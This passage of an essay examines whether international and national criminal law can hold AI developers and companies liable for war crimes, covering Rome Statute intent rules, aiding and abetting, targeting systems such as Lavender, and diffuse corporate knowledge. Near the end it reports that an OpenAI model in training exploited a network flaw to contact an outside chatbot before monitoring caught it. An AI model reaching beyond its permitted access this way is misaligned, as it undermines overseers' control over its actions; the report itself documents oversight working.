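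The families had to show only that their case was more likely than not to be true, whereas a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. They had to prove that Chiquita knowingly gave the AUC substantial help, creating a foreseeable risk that people would be hurt, but not that anyone at the company wanted the killings. Chiquita argued, as Lafarge later did in Paris, that it had paid under threat, but the jury did not accept this.

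The families still had to prove that the AUC was responsible for each death, and the jury found this proven for eight of the nine killings it considered. But the families did not need to trace a particular payment to a particular murder, which would have been almost impossible. Claimants suing a software company in a civil court would have a similar advantage, though they would still have to show that the police who used the software were the ones who tortured them.

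The *Cisco* ruling does not undo this verdict, because American judges had rejected the families' claims under the Alien Tort Statute years earlier and the trial went ahead under Colombian law. American courts can apply foreign law in some disputes between foreigners and an American company. Other victims could sue in the same way, but they would need a foreign law that favours them and a judge willing to apply it. They would probably also have to wait as long as the Colombian families, who began suing in 2007.

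The verdict gave the families money, which the Lafarge employees have not received, but nobody went to prison because of it. In July 2025 a Colombian court convicted seven former Chiquita executives of financing the paramilitaries and sentenced them to about eleven years each. The charge was again support for an armed group, not complicity in the murders for which the Florida jury had held the company liable.

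## Whether existing law reaches individual AI developers

No international court has tried a software developer, and the French case over Amesys's surveillance equipment has not reached trial. Lawyers predicting whether the ICC could convict an engineer or the engineer's manager must apply rules that the court's judges developed in cases about militia leaders. Those who have applied these rules to AI disagree about how far they extend.

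### How AI can contribute to a core crime

Soldiers can use an AI system to choose targets, or release a weapon that finds and attacks targets on its own. A government can use AI to track down members of a group it persecutes. Companies also sell general-purpose models, like the ones behind chatbots, to armed forces, whose officers may use them for purposes the developers never learn about.

The best-documented targeting systems are Gospel and Lavender, which the Israeli military has reportedly used in Gaza. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, describe them mainly from press reports. Gospel proposes buildings to strike, and Lavender scores people from 1 to 100 for their similarity to members of armed groups. The magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 men as possible militants.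 Up to a tenth of its identifications were reportedly wrong, and analysts often spent only twenty seconds on a name, mainly to check that it belonged to a man. Scharf and Bazzy also attribute roughly 25,000 deaths to strikes on targets identified by AI systems. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants, and no court has tested the reports or established the number of deaths.

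In April 2025, *The New York Times* reported on a late 2023 strike in which the AI seems to have worked. An experimental audio tool had estimated the location of Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander, from his phone calls. The strike killed him and more than 125 civilians.

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after *The Guardian* reported that Israeli intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's cloud. Microsoft said its own review had found evidence for parts of the report. This was an admission about how a customer used its product and did not establish that anyone had committed a crime. The evidence on fully autonomous weapons is more limited. Scharf and Bazzy cite reports that a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, operated autonomously in Libya in 2020.

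General-purpose AI models have reached armed forces quickly. OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, and in February 2026 it announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement provided for human responsibility for the use of force. Because the work is secret, outsiders cannot check what officers use the models for.

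Another American company, Anthropic, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views, calling the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless" (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In November, Morse expected the full court to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels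 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

These rulings are about procurement and free speech, not war crimes. But Anthropic also said publicly that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. If a company said this and then sold a model for that use, a prosecutor could easily prove that its managers had known of the danger. A government threat to cancel contracts would not excuse them, because the Rome Statute's defence of duress requires a threat of death or serious bodily harm. Even so, the prosecutor would probably fail at the ICC, where knowing of a danger is usually not enough to convict.

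### Why knowing of a risk is not enough

Article 30 of the Rome Statute sets the general requirement of intent and knowledge. Under it, people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Recklessness, which means seeing a serious risk and going ahead anyway, is a lower standard. An engineer who delivers software to a customer she thinks has a one in five chance of using it for a massacre is reckless, but she does not know that a massacre will occur.

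The ICC's judges at first disagreed about whether a person who foresees a risk and accepts it can be acting with intent. In 2007 the judges who confirmed the charges against the militia leader Thomas Lubanga held that such a person can be. Two years later, other judges rejected this view in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician with his own militia. They pointed out that Article 30 uses the word "will", and that states could have written "may" if they had wanted to cover risks. Earlier drafts had mentioned recklessness and the final text did not, which supported their reading. They held that the accused must have been virtually certain that the consequence would follow unless something unexpected happened. Lubanga's trial judges followed this reading in 2012, and the appeal judges also applied a standard of virtual certainty in 2014.

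*Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) argues that prosecutors will often find such certainty about AI hard to prove. A learning system can depart from what its developers expected, and the developers can say so in their defence.

Other courts have been less strict than the ICC about intent. The Yugoslavia tribunal, following a commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross, held that recklessness is enough for the war crime of attacking civilians. The Swedish judges in the Lundin case can also convict for indifference to a risk. A national court could therefore convict a developer for something the ICC would not punish.

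The ICC's judges have not had to decide whether to assess a commander's intent for each strike separately or for many strikes together. Suppose a commander orders strikes on 10,000 people whom a system has marked as fighters, knowing that it misidentifies one in ten. He is virtually certain that his orders will kill many civilians, but each person on the list is probably a fighter. A prosecutor could argue that Article 30 concerns consequences and that the civilian deaths were a certain consequence of the orders. The defence would reply that the crime is directing a particular attack at civilians, and that any army in a long war is sure to kill some by mistake. The prosecutor's reasoning would apply equally to a war fought without AI, so the defence probably has the better argument.

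### Carrying out the crime

Under Article 25(3)(a), a person can commit a crime alone, jointly with others or through another person. An engineer who secretly trains a targeting system to classify ambulances as tanks, so that an army will destroy them, is guilty as a perpetrator. She is guilty even if the soldiers do not know what she did, because the article applies whether or not the other person is criminally responsible. Some scholars would say she committed the crime "through" the AI system. Coco objects that software is not a person and prefers to treat it as a tool, like a gun, but the engineer is a perpetrator on either view.

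Such sabotage is probably rare. *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons* (Winter, 2021) points out that developers have little to gain from it and usually work in teams, where colleagues would notice.

Joint perpetration requires a common plan that is virtually certain to lead to a crime, and an essential contribution, without which the crime would not have happened. Coco imagines a data analyst who hides a system's false alarms, a software engineer who overrides its safeguards and a general who authorizes the strike, all working together on purpose. All three would be perpetrators. Most developers share no such plan with the soldiers who use their work. Many are also easy to replace, which makes it hard to call their contribution essential.

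### Helping someone else's crime

Aiding and abetting is a more realistic basis for holding a developer liable. A developer's help can come long before the crime and far away from it, so the years between writing code and firing a missile do not in themselves rule out liability. The main obstacle at the ICC is the purpose requirement in Article 25(3)(c). Coco notes that helpers need not share the perpetrator's intent. In a genocide case, for example, they need only know that the perpetrator wants to destroy the group. But they must still help for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and most developers want only to build a working product and earn a salary.

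Article 25(3)(d) is easier to satisfy in one respect. It covers anyone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose. The contributor must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or act "in the knowledge of the intention of the group to commit the crime".

Suppose officers of a security service ask a company to adapt its face recognition software. They tell the lead engineer that they will use it to find members of a religious minority and lock them up in camps. She disapproves but finishes the job because she wants her bonus, and the arrests follow. Under Article 25(3)(c), she could argue that facilitating the arrests was never her purpose. That argument would not help her under Article 25(3)(d), because she knew what the group intended. The result here is close to the one under the French knowledge standard in the Lafarge case.

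Coco gives a similar example of a supplier who keeps maintaining a system despite knowing that the client plans to use it for crimes. Article 25(3)(d) is the rule in the Statute most likely to apply to an ordinary commercial developer, but it has limits.

To convict a developer under Article 25(3)(d) of the Rome Statute, the prosecutor must identify a group of people with a criminal purpose. An army as a whole has lawful tasks, so the group would have to be the particular officers who planned the crime. The developer must also have known that the group intended to commit the specific crime charged. In 2014 the ICC convicted Germain Katanga under this provision for contributing to an attack on the Congolese village of Bogoro, in which fighters murdered civilians. The judges acquitted him of rape and sexual slavery, although fighters had committed those crimes too, because the evidence did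 not show that those crimes were part of the group's common purpose.

A minor contribution may not be enough either. In Mbarushimana (2011), ICC judges warned that without some threshold the provision could cover every grocer, landlord or utility provider who dealt with a criminal group. They required a significant contribution, as the trial judges in Katanga later did. A general model that officers use to summarise reports resembles a utility, unlike a version that the company has trained to pick out members of a minority.

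### When no human intended the crime

Assisting is criminal only if there is an underlying crime. Suppose a company sells an army a system for recognising military vehicles. The system misidentifies a school bus as a troop carrier, an operator accepts the identification, and a pilot fires, killing twenty children. The war crime of attacking civilians requires that someone intentionally directed the attack at civilians, but the operator and the pilot both thought they were attacking soldiers. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the required intent or knowledge.

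An AI targeting system cannot be guilty of a war crime, because it is not a person and has no intent. If nobody in the chain of command knew that the target was a civilian bus, nobody committed a war crime. The developer is then not an accomplice, even if she knew that the system often misclassified buses as troop carriers, because there is no principal (the person who commits the crime).

Scharf and Bazzy write that the operator's liability depends on whether the mistake was reasonable. Reasonableness matters in many national systems, but Article 32 does not expressly require it. At the ICC, even a careless operator who honestly trusted the machine could escape conviction for attacking civilians.

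This gap in the law protects careless developers but not malicious ones. An engineer who deliberately made an AI system confuse buses with troop carriers would be the perpetrator, and she could be liable even if no one else was guilty.

The problem of finding a guilty principal also disappears when a system does what its users want. In the Biari strike, the audio tool apparently found the right man, and people in the Israeli military had reportedly warned that killing him would require destroying several apartment buildings. If that strike was a crime, it was because commanders knew that it would cause clearly excessive harm to civilians. No court has decided whether they did. If one convicted them, there would be a principal, and a court could then consider what the tool's developers had known. Surveillance for persecution is similar, since the police officers who arrest and torture people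 intend to do so. Developers of accurate systems for brutal customers therefore face a greater legal risk than developers of faulty systems that kill by mistake.

The law on states does not reliably fill the gap. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI reports that governments disagree about when a malfunction breaches the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law (IHL). The United States holds that unintended harm to civilians from an equipment failure "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland says that states remain responsible for unlawful harm caused by their autonomous weapons, including when the weapons malfunction. The proportionality rule forbids attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm, so an attack can cause far more of it than expected without breaking the rule.

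Some scholars would punish negligence or impose strict liability, which requires no guilty mind. Coco discusses a proposal by Christine Carpenter to apply strict liability to "ultrahazardous" AI attacks, meaning those whose dangers reasonable care cannot remove. Either change would make it easier to convict developers, but both would depart sharply from Article 30. A person who made an honest error in testing software could then face the same court as a person who planned a massacre. Coco suggests that states consider lower mental thresholds where needed to hold people accountable.

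### Four test cases

Coco tests the existing rules on four invented cases.

| Case | Coco's answer | What could defeat the charge |
|---|---|---|
| A state's cyberwarfare specialist corrupts the enemy's targeting data so that its weapons strike hospitals and shelters | Guilty as a perpetrator of attacking civilians | The court may not regard corrupting data as an "attack" |
| A general deploys an autonomous weapon despite knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters, and it destroys a school | Could be guilty as a perpetrator where recklessness is enough | The ICC's demand for virtual certainty |
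| An engineer at a state intelligence agency designs a social media algorithm to promote incitement against a minority, and mobs attack its members | Could be guilty of instigating the attacks | Proof that the attackers had already made up their minds |
| An intelligence officer oversees a system that flags people by ethnicity and religion, and the government uses it to detain them | Could be guilty of aiding persecution where knowledge is enough | The ICC's purpose standard |

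Whether the general could be convicted depends heavily on the court. He knew about earlier errors, which is good evidence of recklessness, but an ICC prosecutor would probably have to prove he was virtually certain that the weapon would hit civilians this time. Coco doubts that superior responsibility would help the prosecutor, because the weapon is not a subordinate.

The engineer who built the algorithm would be charged under Article 25(3)(b), which covers people who solicit or induce a crime. She would not need to have met the attackers, but her work must have influenced their decision. Coco suggests looking for evidence in internal messages and design choices. This case is relatively easy because she wanted the algorithm to spread incitement. An engineer at an ordinary social media company might promote the same posts only because they keep users on the site. Some tribunals have convicted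 instigators who were aware of a substantial likelihood that a crime would follow, but under Article 30 that awareness might not be enough.

Coco may be too quick to conclude that the intelligence officer had knowledge. The officer recognised the system's biases and its "potential for misuse", but that shows awareness of a risk, and the government had not yet detained anyone. A court applying the knowledge standard would want proof that the officer knew of the plan to detain people, or kept the system running after the arrests began.

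All four work for a state. Three are officials or officers who can see at least part of its plans, and the engineer works inside an intelligence agency. An employee of a private company usually knows less about the customer's plans, so Coco's answers probably overstate how easily the law would reach most AI developers.

### "Digital subordinates"

Scharf and Bazzy want judges to close the gap without a new treaty. They think states are unlikely to agree on one, and that reopening the Geneva Conventions might weaken them. They first propose treating AI systems as "digital subordinates" under the rules on superior responsibility. A commander would have to "train" the system by having it designed and tested properly, monitor it, and override it when necessary. The duty to punish would apply to the people responsible, since software cannot be disciplined.

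They would also treat developers, procurement officers and operators as de facto commanders, arguing that a system which filters targets in advance moves the real decision away from the battlefield. A programmer who sets the score at which a person becomes a target may influence who dies more than the officer who approves the strike. That is a good description of how such systems can work, but it does not fit Article 28 of the Rome Statute.

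Article 28 makes superiors responsible for crimes "committed by" forces or subordinates under their effective control. If an AI system cannot commit a crime, its superior cannot be responsible for one under the article. Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI has no agency or intent, so calling the system a subordinate does not make it capable of committing a crime. The international lawyer Alessandra Spadaro, whom Coco cites, also objects that controlling a weapon is different from commanding people.

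Developers rarely have the necessary control either. ICC judges define it as the material ability to prevent or repress crimes, or to refer them to the authorities. A company that runs its model on its own servers might be able to switch it off, and the American judges who ruled against Anthropic worried about restricted models shutting down during an operation. But being able to switch off a tool would not give the company authority over the soldiers using it. A company that has handed over its software for a classified network may not even be able to see how it is being used.

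Superior responsibility appeals to Scharf and Bazzy partly because military commanders can be guilty if they "should have known" of the crimes. Under Article 28, however, civilian superiors are guilty only if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. Most developers are civilians, so the "should have known" standard would apply to them only if a court found that they were effectively acting as military commanders. Article 22's ban on reasoning by analogy is another obstacle, because "digital subordinate" is an analogy.

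Existing law does cover the simpler case in which human soldiers use an AI system to commit crimes. Their commander can be convicted under Article 28 if he knew or should have known about the crimes and did nothing. An engineering director might similarly be liable for her staff if they knowingly took part in a customer's crimes, though judges would have to accept that helping to commit a crime counts as committing it under Article 28.

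### "Digital co-perpetrators"

In their second proposal, Scharf and Bazzy would treat the AI system as a "digital co-perpetrator" and convict people as accomplices if they knowingly contribute to a system that makes unlawful attacks more likely. They rely on Katanga's conviction, which they read as giving contribution and causation priority over mental state. Katanga could be convicted without carrying out the attack on Bogoro himself, and in their view a developer who supplies a dangerous targeting system plays a comparable role.

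The Katanga judgment is a weak basis for holding AI developers liable. Katanga helped human fighters who intended to kill civilians, and the judges found that he knew this. Article 25(3)(d) of the Rome Statute requires knowledge of what a "group of persons" intends, and an AI system is not a person and cannot form an intention. The judges also read Article 30 as requiring virtual certainty that a consequence will occur, the standard from the Bemba case. Scharf and Bazzy argue for a lower standard that would cover people who proceed despite a substantial risk, and at one point they would include those who "should have known".

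They add that their approach would remove developers' incentive to stay ignorant of how their systems work. A "should have known" standard might do that, but under the Statute's actual test, a developer who avoids learning about the customer is still less likely to be liable than one who asks.

### Joint criminal enterprise

Winter looks instead to joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine that the Yugoslavia tribunal set out in the Tadić case in 1999. Under this doctrine, people who take part in a shared criminal plan are guilty of the crimes it involves. The extended form also covers some crimes outside the plan. If soldiers and politicians plan to expel a minority from a town, and some of the soldiers murder people during the expulsion, a politician who planned only the expulsion can also be guilty of the murders. This requires that the murders were a natural and foreseeable result of the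 plan, and that he knew they might happen and went ahead anyway.

Winter applies this to three groups of developers. He would presume that programmers inside the armed forces could foresee crimes arising from the plan, and that developers of general commercial software could not. For defence contractors he would presume neither, and a court would ask what each person had worked on. Someone who built target recognition would probably have known of its weaknesses, but someone who built navigation or fuel monitoring probably would not. To help prosecutors, he suggests that autonomous weapons carry recorders like those on aircraft, and that states and companies keep lists of everyone who contributed to the code.

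Joint criminal enterprise is not in the Rome Statute, and Winter acknowledges that the ICC does not endorse the extended form. Scharf and Bazzy also reject it, noting that the Cambodian war crimes tribunal found no basis for it in the customary law of 1975. The extended form would allow liability for the kind of recklessness that ICC judges have excluded from Article 30.

Even where a court accepts the doctrine, Winter's conditions exclude most developers. He says that the shared plan must itself be criminal, and that a lawful plan which goes wrong is not enough. He suggests that the common purpose of military programmers will probably be preparing to fight enemy forces, which is not a crime. He also says that the court must first establish another person's crime, including that person's guilty mind. This requirement is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that a commander's accidental violation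 would be enough. The school bus example involves neither a criminal plan nor a principal crime.

Winter turns to joint criminal enterprise partly because he thinks aiding and abetting is too narrow. He cites the Tadić judges' statement that a helper's acts must be "specifically directed" to assist a particular crime. But in 2014 the same tribunal's appeal judges held that specific direction is not a separate requirement, and that knowingly giving substantial help is enough. Courts that follow this view can reach a developer who knew of a customer's crimes without using joint criminal enterprise.

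Joint criminal enterprise would extend the liability of a developer who knowingly joined a criminal plan. If programmers built a system to help an army expel a minority, they could already be guilty of contributing to the expulsion under Article 25(3)(d). The doctrine could also make them guilty of murders they foresaw but did not intend. For either charge, the prosecutor must prove that the developer knew about the plan, and in a large company the people who wrote the code may not be the ones who met the customer.

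## Whether diffuse development leaves no individual to convict

When many people contribute to a decision, it can be hard to say who is responsible for the result. The American political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), where he was writing about governments. His *Designing Responsibility* (2017) applied the idea to oil companies and banks. If it also applies to companies that build AI, their products could help an army kill civilians without any employee having committed a crime.

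### The problem of many hands

To convict someone of helping with a war crime, a prosecutor must prove that the same person contributed to the crime and had the mental state the law requires. In a small firm this is often possible. Bruno Tesch, for example, knew what the SS was doing with the Zyklon B his firm supplied and could have stopped the deliveries. In a large company, staff may know about a danger but have no power to act on it, and the managers who do have that power may never hear of it, even if nobody lies or hides anything.

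Punishing each person for a small part in the disaster does not solve the problem. Thompson points out that the sum of every individual's mistakes still falls far short of the harm. If an evaluator marks a report on a dangerous fault as "medium priority" when it should have been "high", and forty people die partly because of this, a court can hardly sentence her for forty deaths.

The arms trade already offers an example. Tom Hamilton, whom van Sliedregt cites, proposed prosecuting arms suppliers under Article 25(3)(d) of the Rome Statute, which covers contributing to a group's crime. He admitted that this would work only against small brokers and sole traders, because the prosecutor must prove what the accused knew about the use of the weapons and connect the sale to a crime. A sole trader handles the sale and shipment and follows the news about the customer, so the same person makes the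 sale and has the knowledge.

Several writers have applied Thompson's problem to AI. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) builds on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who had applied the problem to ordinary software. She observed that nobody in a software company is responsible for every development decision, and that separate groups of engineers write different parts of a system, which also relies on code from other firms. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that responsibility, control and knowledge are just as fragmented among those who build and run AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), and that no participant has "a complete view" of the risks.

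Machine learning makes it harder still to trace an error to a person. An investigator can usually find out who wrote a bad memo. But as *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out, a trained model combines the work of its many contributors into a single artifact. If the model mistakes a farmer for a gunman, the cause may be a combination of the photographs, the labels and the training settings, and there may be no way to tell whose contribution was decisive.

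*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a separate difficulty, which Andreas Matthias named the "responsibility gap" in 2004. A learning machine may behave in ways its maker could not foresee, so it is hard to blame the maker even if only one person built it.

### From training data to a strike

*What's my role?* (2024) lists some of the people involved in using AI in safety-critical systems: developers, engineers, suppliers of components and data, project managers, operators, investors and regulators. Together, they might produce a model that picks out armed men in drone video.

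Contractors collect the video and label each person in it as armed or unarmed. They know how blurred the pictures are and how often they guessed, but they may not know that the customer is an army.

Developers then train the model many times with different settings and keep the version that scores best. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, the score may be a single number, such as average accuracy on a test set. An average can hide the errors that matter most. If 200 of the 10,000 images in a test set show people carrying farm tools, a model that mistakes the people in half of those 200 for gunmen and classifies every other image correctly still scores 99 percent.

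Evaluators look for weaknesses like this, so they are the most likely to notice the problem with farm tools. They know how often the model fails in tests, but they may not know whether the customer will fly its drones over farmland or desert. The managers who approve the release usually work from a summary of the tests, so what they know depends on what somebody chose to include.

Another contractor, or the army's own engineers, connects the model to drones, maps and weapons and sets the score at which a person becomes a target. The people who do this work know the threshold but often know little about how the model was trained. The European Union's AI Act responds to such divisions by giving duties to different firms along the chain. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that firms supplying the tools that AI agents use often fall outside the Act's categories, and suggests that a central body such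 as the EU's AI Office should pool what the other firms report. Pooling reports would not help here, because the Act exempts systems that armies use exclusively for military purposes.

Finally, the officers who use the system know the district, the enemy and what happened after each strike. They have probably never heard of the 200 images, but they may still get the blame. *The Conscience Fallacy* cites Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for when an operator with little control over an automated system is blamed for its failure. Sanchi's *Artificial Intelligence War Crimes* similarly objects to scapegoating an officer after a defective autonomous weapon kills people nobody planned to kill.

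### Three employees and an executive

Suppose a company has sold this model to an army that is fighting rebels. One of the company's evaluators finds that the model mistakes half of the people carrying hoes and rakes for gunmen. She files a report that nobody outside her team opens. A sales engineer visits the client and learns that the army flies the drones over a valley full of small farms, but he has seen only the 99 percent score. A support engineer receives a request to remove the screen on which an army analyst approved each target before a strike. He removes it, assuming the army has good reason to trust the model.

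In March an executive renews the contract for two years. Her one-page summary gives the accuracy as 99 percent and adds that the client is satisfied and pays on time. That summer, strikes based on the model's identifications kill forty farmers.

The army's commanders have seen from their own footage that many of the dead were carrying tools. They continue because they want the farmers out of the valley. This is a war crime, and the company has supplied part of the means.

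None of the four employees is likely to be an accomplice. The evaluator knew about the fault but only reported it. The sales engineer knew about the farms but thought the model was nearly perfect and that analysts were checking its work. The support engineer made the crime easier by removing the check but knew about neither the fault nor the farms. The executive could have refused the renewal, but she knew none of the three facts. None of the four knew that the commanders intended to attack civilians or wanted to help them do so.

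Together, the three facts mean that the model will mark farmers as targets and that no analyst will intervene. But they do not show what the commanders wanted. Even a court that pooled the facts would have to infer that an army that drops human review over farmland knows whom it is killing. Some judges might accept this inference. Others, following the Lebanon tribunal, would ask whether it was the only reasonable one, and the company could reply that the army might have trusted the 99 percent score.

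| Rule | What the prosecutor must prove | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Rome Statute | A person helped in order to facilitate the crime, or knew what the group intended | No employee convicted; the Court cannot try the company |
| Rome working paper, 3 July 1998 | The Court has convicted a person in control, who acted with the company's explicit consent | Company not liable |
| Malabo Protocol, Article 46C | Someone in the company knew, or should have known, the relevant facts, even if staff each held only some of them | Company possibly liable |
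| France, Criminal Code, Article 121-2 | An organ or representative committed the offence for the company | Company not liable |
| EU, Directive 2017/1371, Article 6 | A person in a leading position committed the offence, or failed to supervise a subordinate who did | Company not liable |
| Australia, Criminal Code, section 12.3 | The board or a senior manager allowed the offence, or the corporate culture encouraged or tolerated it | Doubtful |

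Under the 1998 text, the Court could not convict the company without convicting a person in control of it. Of the four, only the executive might have been in control, and she has committed no crime. Even if the support engineer had known everything and been convicted, the company would have escaped conviction because he did not control it. The text therefore gave the most protection to companies that shared information poorly among their staff.

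The French rule does not require a prior conviction, but it fails for almost the same reason. The executive may well be the company's representative, but she did not know enough to commit the offence, and the others are probably not representatives. The EU rule, which covers only fraud, applies only if poor supervision allowed a subordinate to commit an offence. The executive did supervise her staff poorly, but the rule does not apply because her subordinates are innocent.

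Australian prosecutors would need evidence about how the company worked. Van Sliedregt writes that courts can find corporate fault in flawed procedures or informal practices that management approved, encouraged or condoned. Evidence that managers had told evaluators never to send their reports to the sales team might be enough to show fault, but evidence of one report that nobody happened to open probably would not be.

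### Companies with non-profit parents

The 1998 United Nations working paper might also have left out some AI companies, because it covered only corporations whose "concrete, real or dominant objective" was private profit or benefit.

OpenAI operates through a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, oversees it. If a company with this structure had sold the targeting model, its lawyers could have argued that its dominant objective was its public mission. The argument would probably have failed, since a company that sells software to an army for money is obviously seeking private benefit. But the word "dominant" would have led to a long dispute about charters and investors' rights before the trial reached the farmers' deaths.

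The foundation would have been in a stronger position, because the text exempted registered non-profits. The exemption could matter if people at the foundation took part in safety decisions. At OpenAI, the board committee that oversees these decisions belongs to its foundation, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Suppose a similar committee had read the evaluator's report and raised no objection. The prosecutor would then have had to show that its members were also in a position of control "within" the for-profit company. This would have been easy if they also sat on that company's board. Otherwise, the best-informed people would have belonged to a body that the Court could not try.

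### Scattered knowledge and missing intent

The philosophers Braham and van Hees divide Thompson's problem in two. In a "responsibility void", none of the people involved is responsible for the outcome. When responsibility is "fragmented", at least some of them are responsible, but for different features of the outcome. Braham and van Hees are writing about moral responsibility, but criminal law needs a similar distinction between knowledge that is divided among a company's staff and criminal intent that nobody had.

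In the example so far, the commanders committed a crime and the company's staff each knew part of the facts about it. A rule on aggregated knowledge, such as the one in Article 46C, can combine what they knew and attribute it to the company.

If the army's cameras were instead too poor to show what the dead were carrying, and the commanders honestly believed they were killing gunmen, there would be no war crime at the ICC for the company to assist, as in the school bus example. This would be so even though the model, the contract and the forty dead farmers were the same. Pooling what the evaluator and the two engineers knew would only show that the company could have predicted the commanders' mistake.

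A prosecutor might try to avoid this by charging the company as the perpetrator, on the theory that it attacked the farmers through soldiers who did not know the truth. That theory might work against a saboteur, but the company in the example renewed a licence. It did not choose the targets, control the army or direct the attack.

The same difficulty is even clearer with genocide. One employee may know that most people in the valley belong to a religious minority, and another may know that the model marks them as targets. Combining what the two employees know does not show that the company intends to destroy the minority. Article 46C's test for a company's policy would not show that intent either, because the most reasonable explanation for renewing a profitable contract is profit.

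Aggregation therefore does not resolve accidents caused by faulty AI, which are the usual examples of an accountability gap. Sanchi proposes administrative liability for them, modelled on the rules for companies, but leaves open whether it should fall on military personnel or on the weapon's developers. An administrative penalty could be imposed without anyone having criminal intent, but it would not be a conviction for a war crime.

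### Is knowledge really so scattered?

In 1980, Thompson argued that holding officials personally responsible was better than automatically blaming whoever was in charge or blaming everyone together. In a later essay, he rejected two excuses that AI developers might use.

One excuse is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." In a company that can replace any engineer within a month, every engineer could say this, so if the excuse worked for one, it would work for all. Swedish law on accomplices rejects it.

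The other excuse is ignorance, which Thompson rejects if it was deliberate or negligent. An executive can be to blame even if she did not foresee the particular mistake, as long as she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for instance because her staff were under pressure to finish quickly. By this standard, the executive who renewed the contract on a one-page summary is probably to blame. But negligence is seldom enough for a core crime, so many people who are morally responsible for a disaster will not be criminally responsible for it.

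The disasters Thompson examines also suggest that warnings reach people in authority more often than the problem of many hands implies. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, senior FBI officials in Washington ignored repeated warnings from their field officers. Before the 2010 explosion that killed 11 workers on a BP drilling rig, managers approved engineers' requests to use riskier pipes and casings than the company's standards allowed. Before the financial crisis, some analysts at the credit rating agencies knew they were giving high ratings to nearly worthless securities. Rating securities of this kind brought in almost half of Moody's revenue in the year before the collapse.

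Investigators can also make responsibility look more diffuse than it was. The 9/11 Commission chose not to blame individuals because, as one of its chairmen later explained, a list of culprits would have "blown the commission apart". It therefore wrote that "information was not shared" without identifying who had failed to share it. Prosecutors have to name defendants and can seize emails, so they may find someone whom a public inquiry would leave out. In the Lafarge case, minutes and messages led investigators to the chief executive.

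Thompson chose these cases to illustrate his argument, and investigators have less to find in organizations where the warnings never reached anyone. His examples show that someone in a large organization often has both knowledge and power, but they do not show how often no one does.

### Who decides at OpenAI, and what the company writes down

Thousands of people may work on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, but only a few decide whether to release it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

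OpenAI described its current procedures in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. As 日本時事新聞 reports, a model is first researched in a closed environment, then used by the company's own staff, and then released to outside customers. Before each move, it must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. For its most advanced models, the company publishes the results of performance and safety tests in a system card. An executive could hardly claim not to have known about a fault described in her own company's system card.

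OpenAI also wants to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about how risky a system is, already used in aviation and nuclear power. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". A safety case is useful to a prosecutor because its author has to collect facts from different teams and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, so whoever approves it has those facts in one place.

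Outsiders will hold some of the evidence too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced that four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside. The rules cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Thompson thinks overseers need both knowledge and independence, and that the two conflict because people learn most about an organization by getting close to it. The rules on conflicts of interest are an attempt to manage this tension.

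Company logs can show when people learned of a problem. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the run after two and a half hours. Nobody suggests that this was a war crime, but a prosecutor investigating the forty deaths would want a similar timeline, showing the minute each person at the company received each warning.

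Other companies may soon keep more records of this kind. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies have agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

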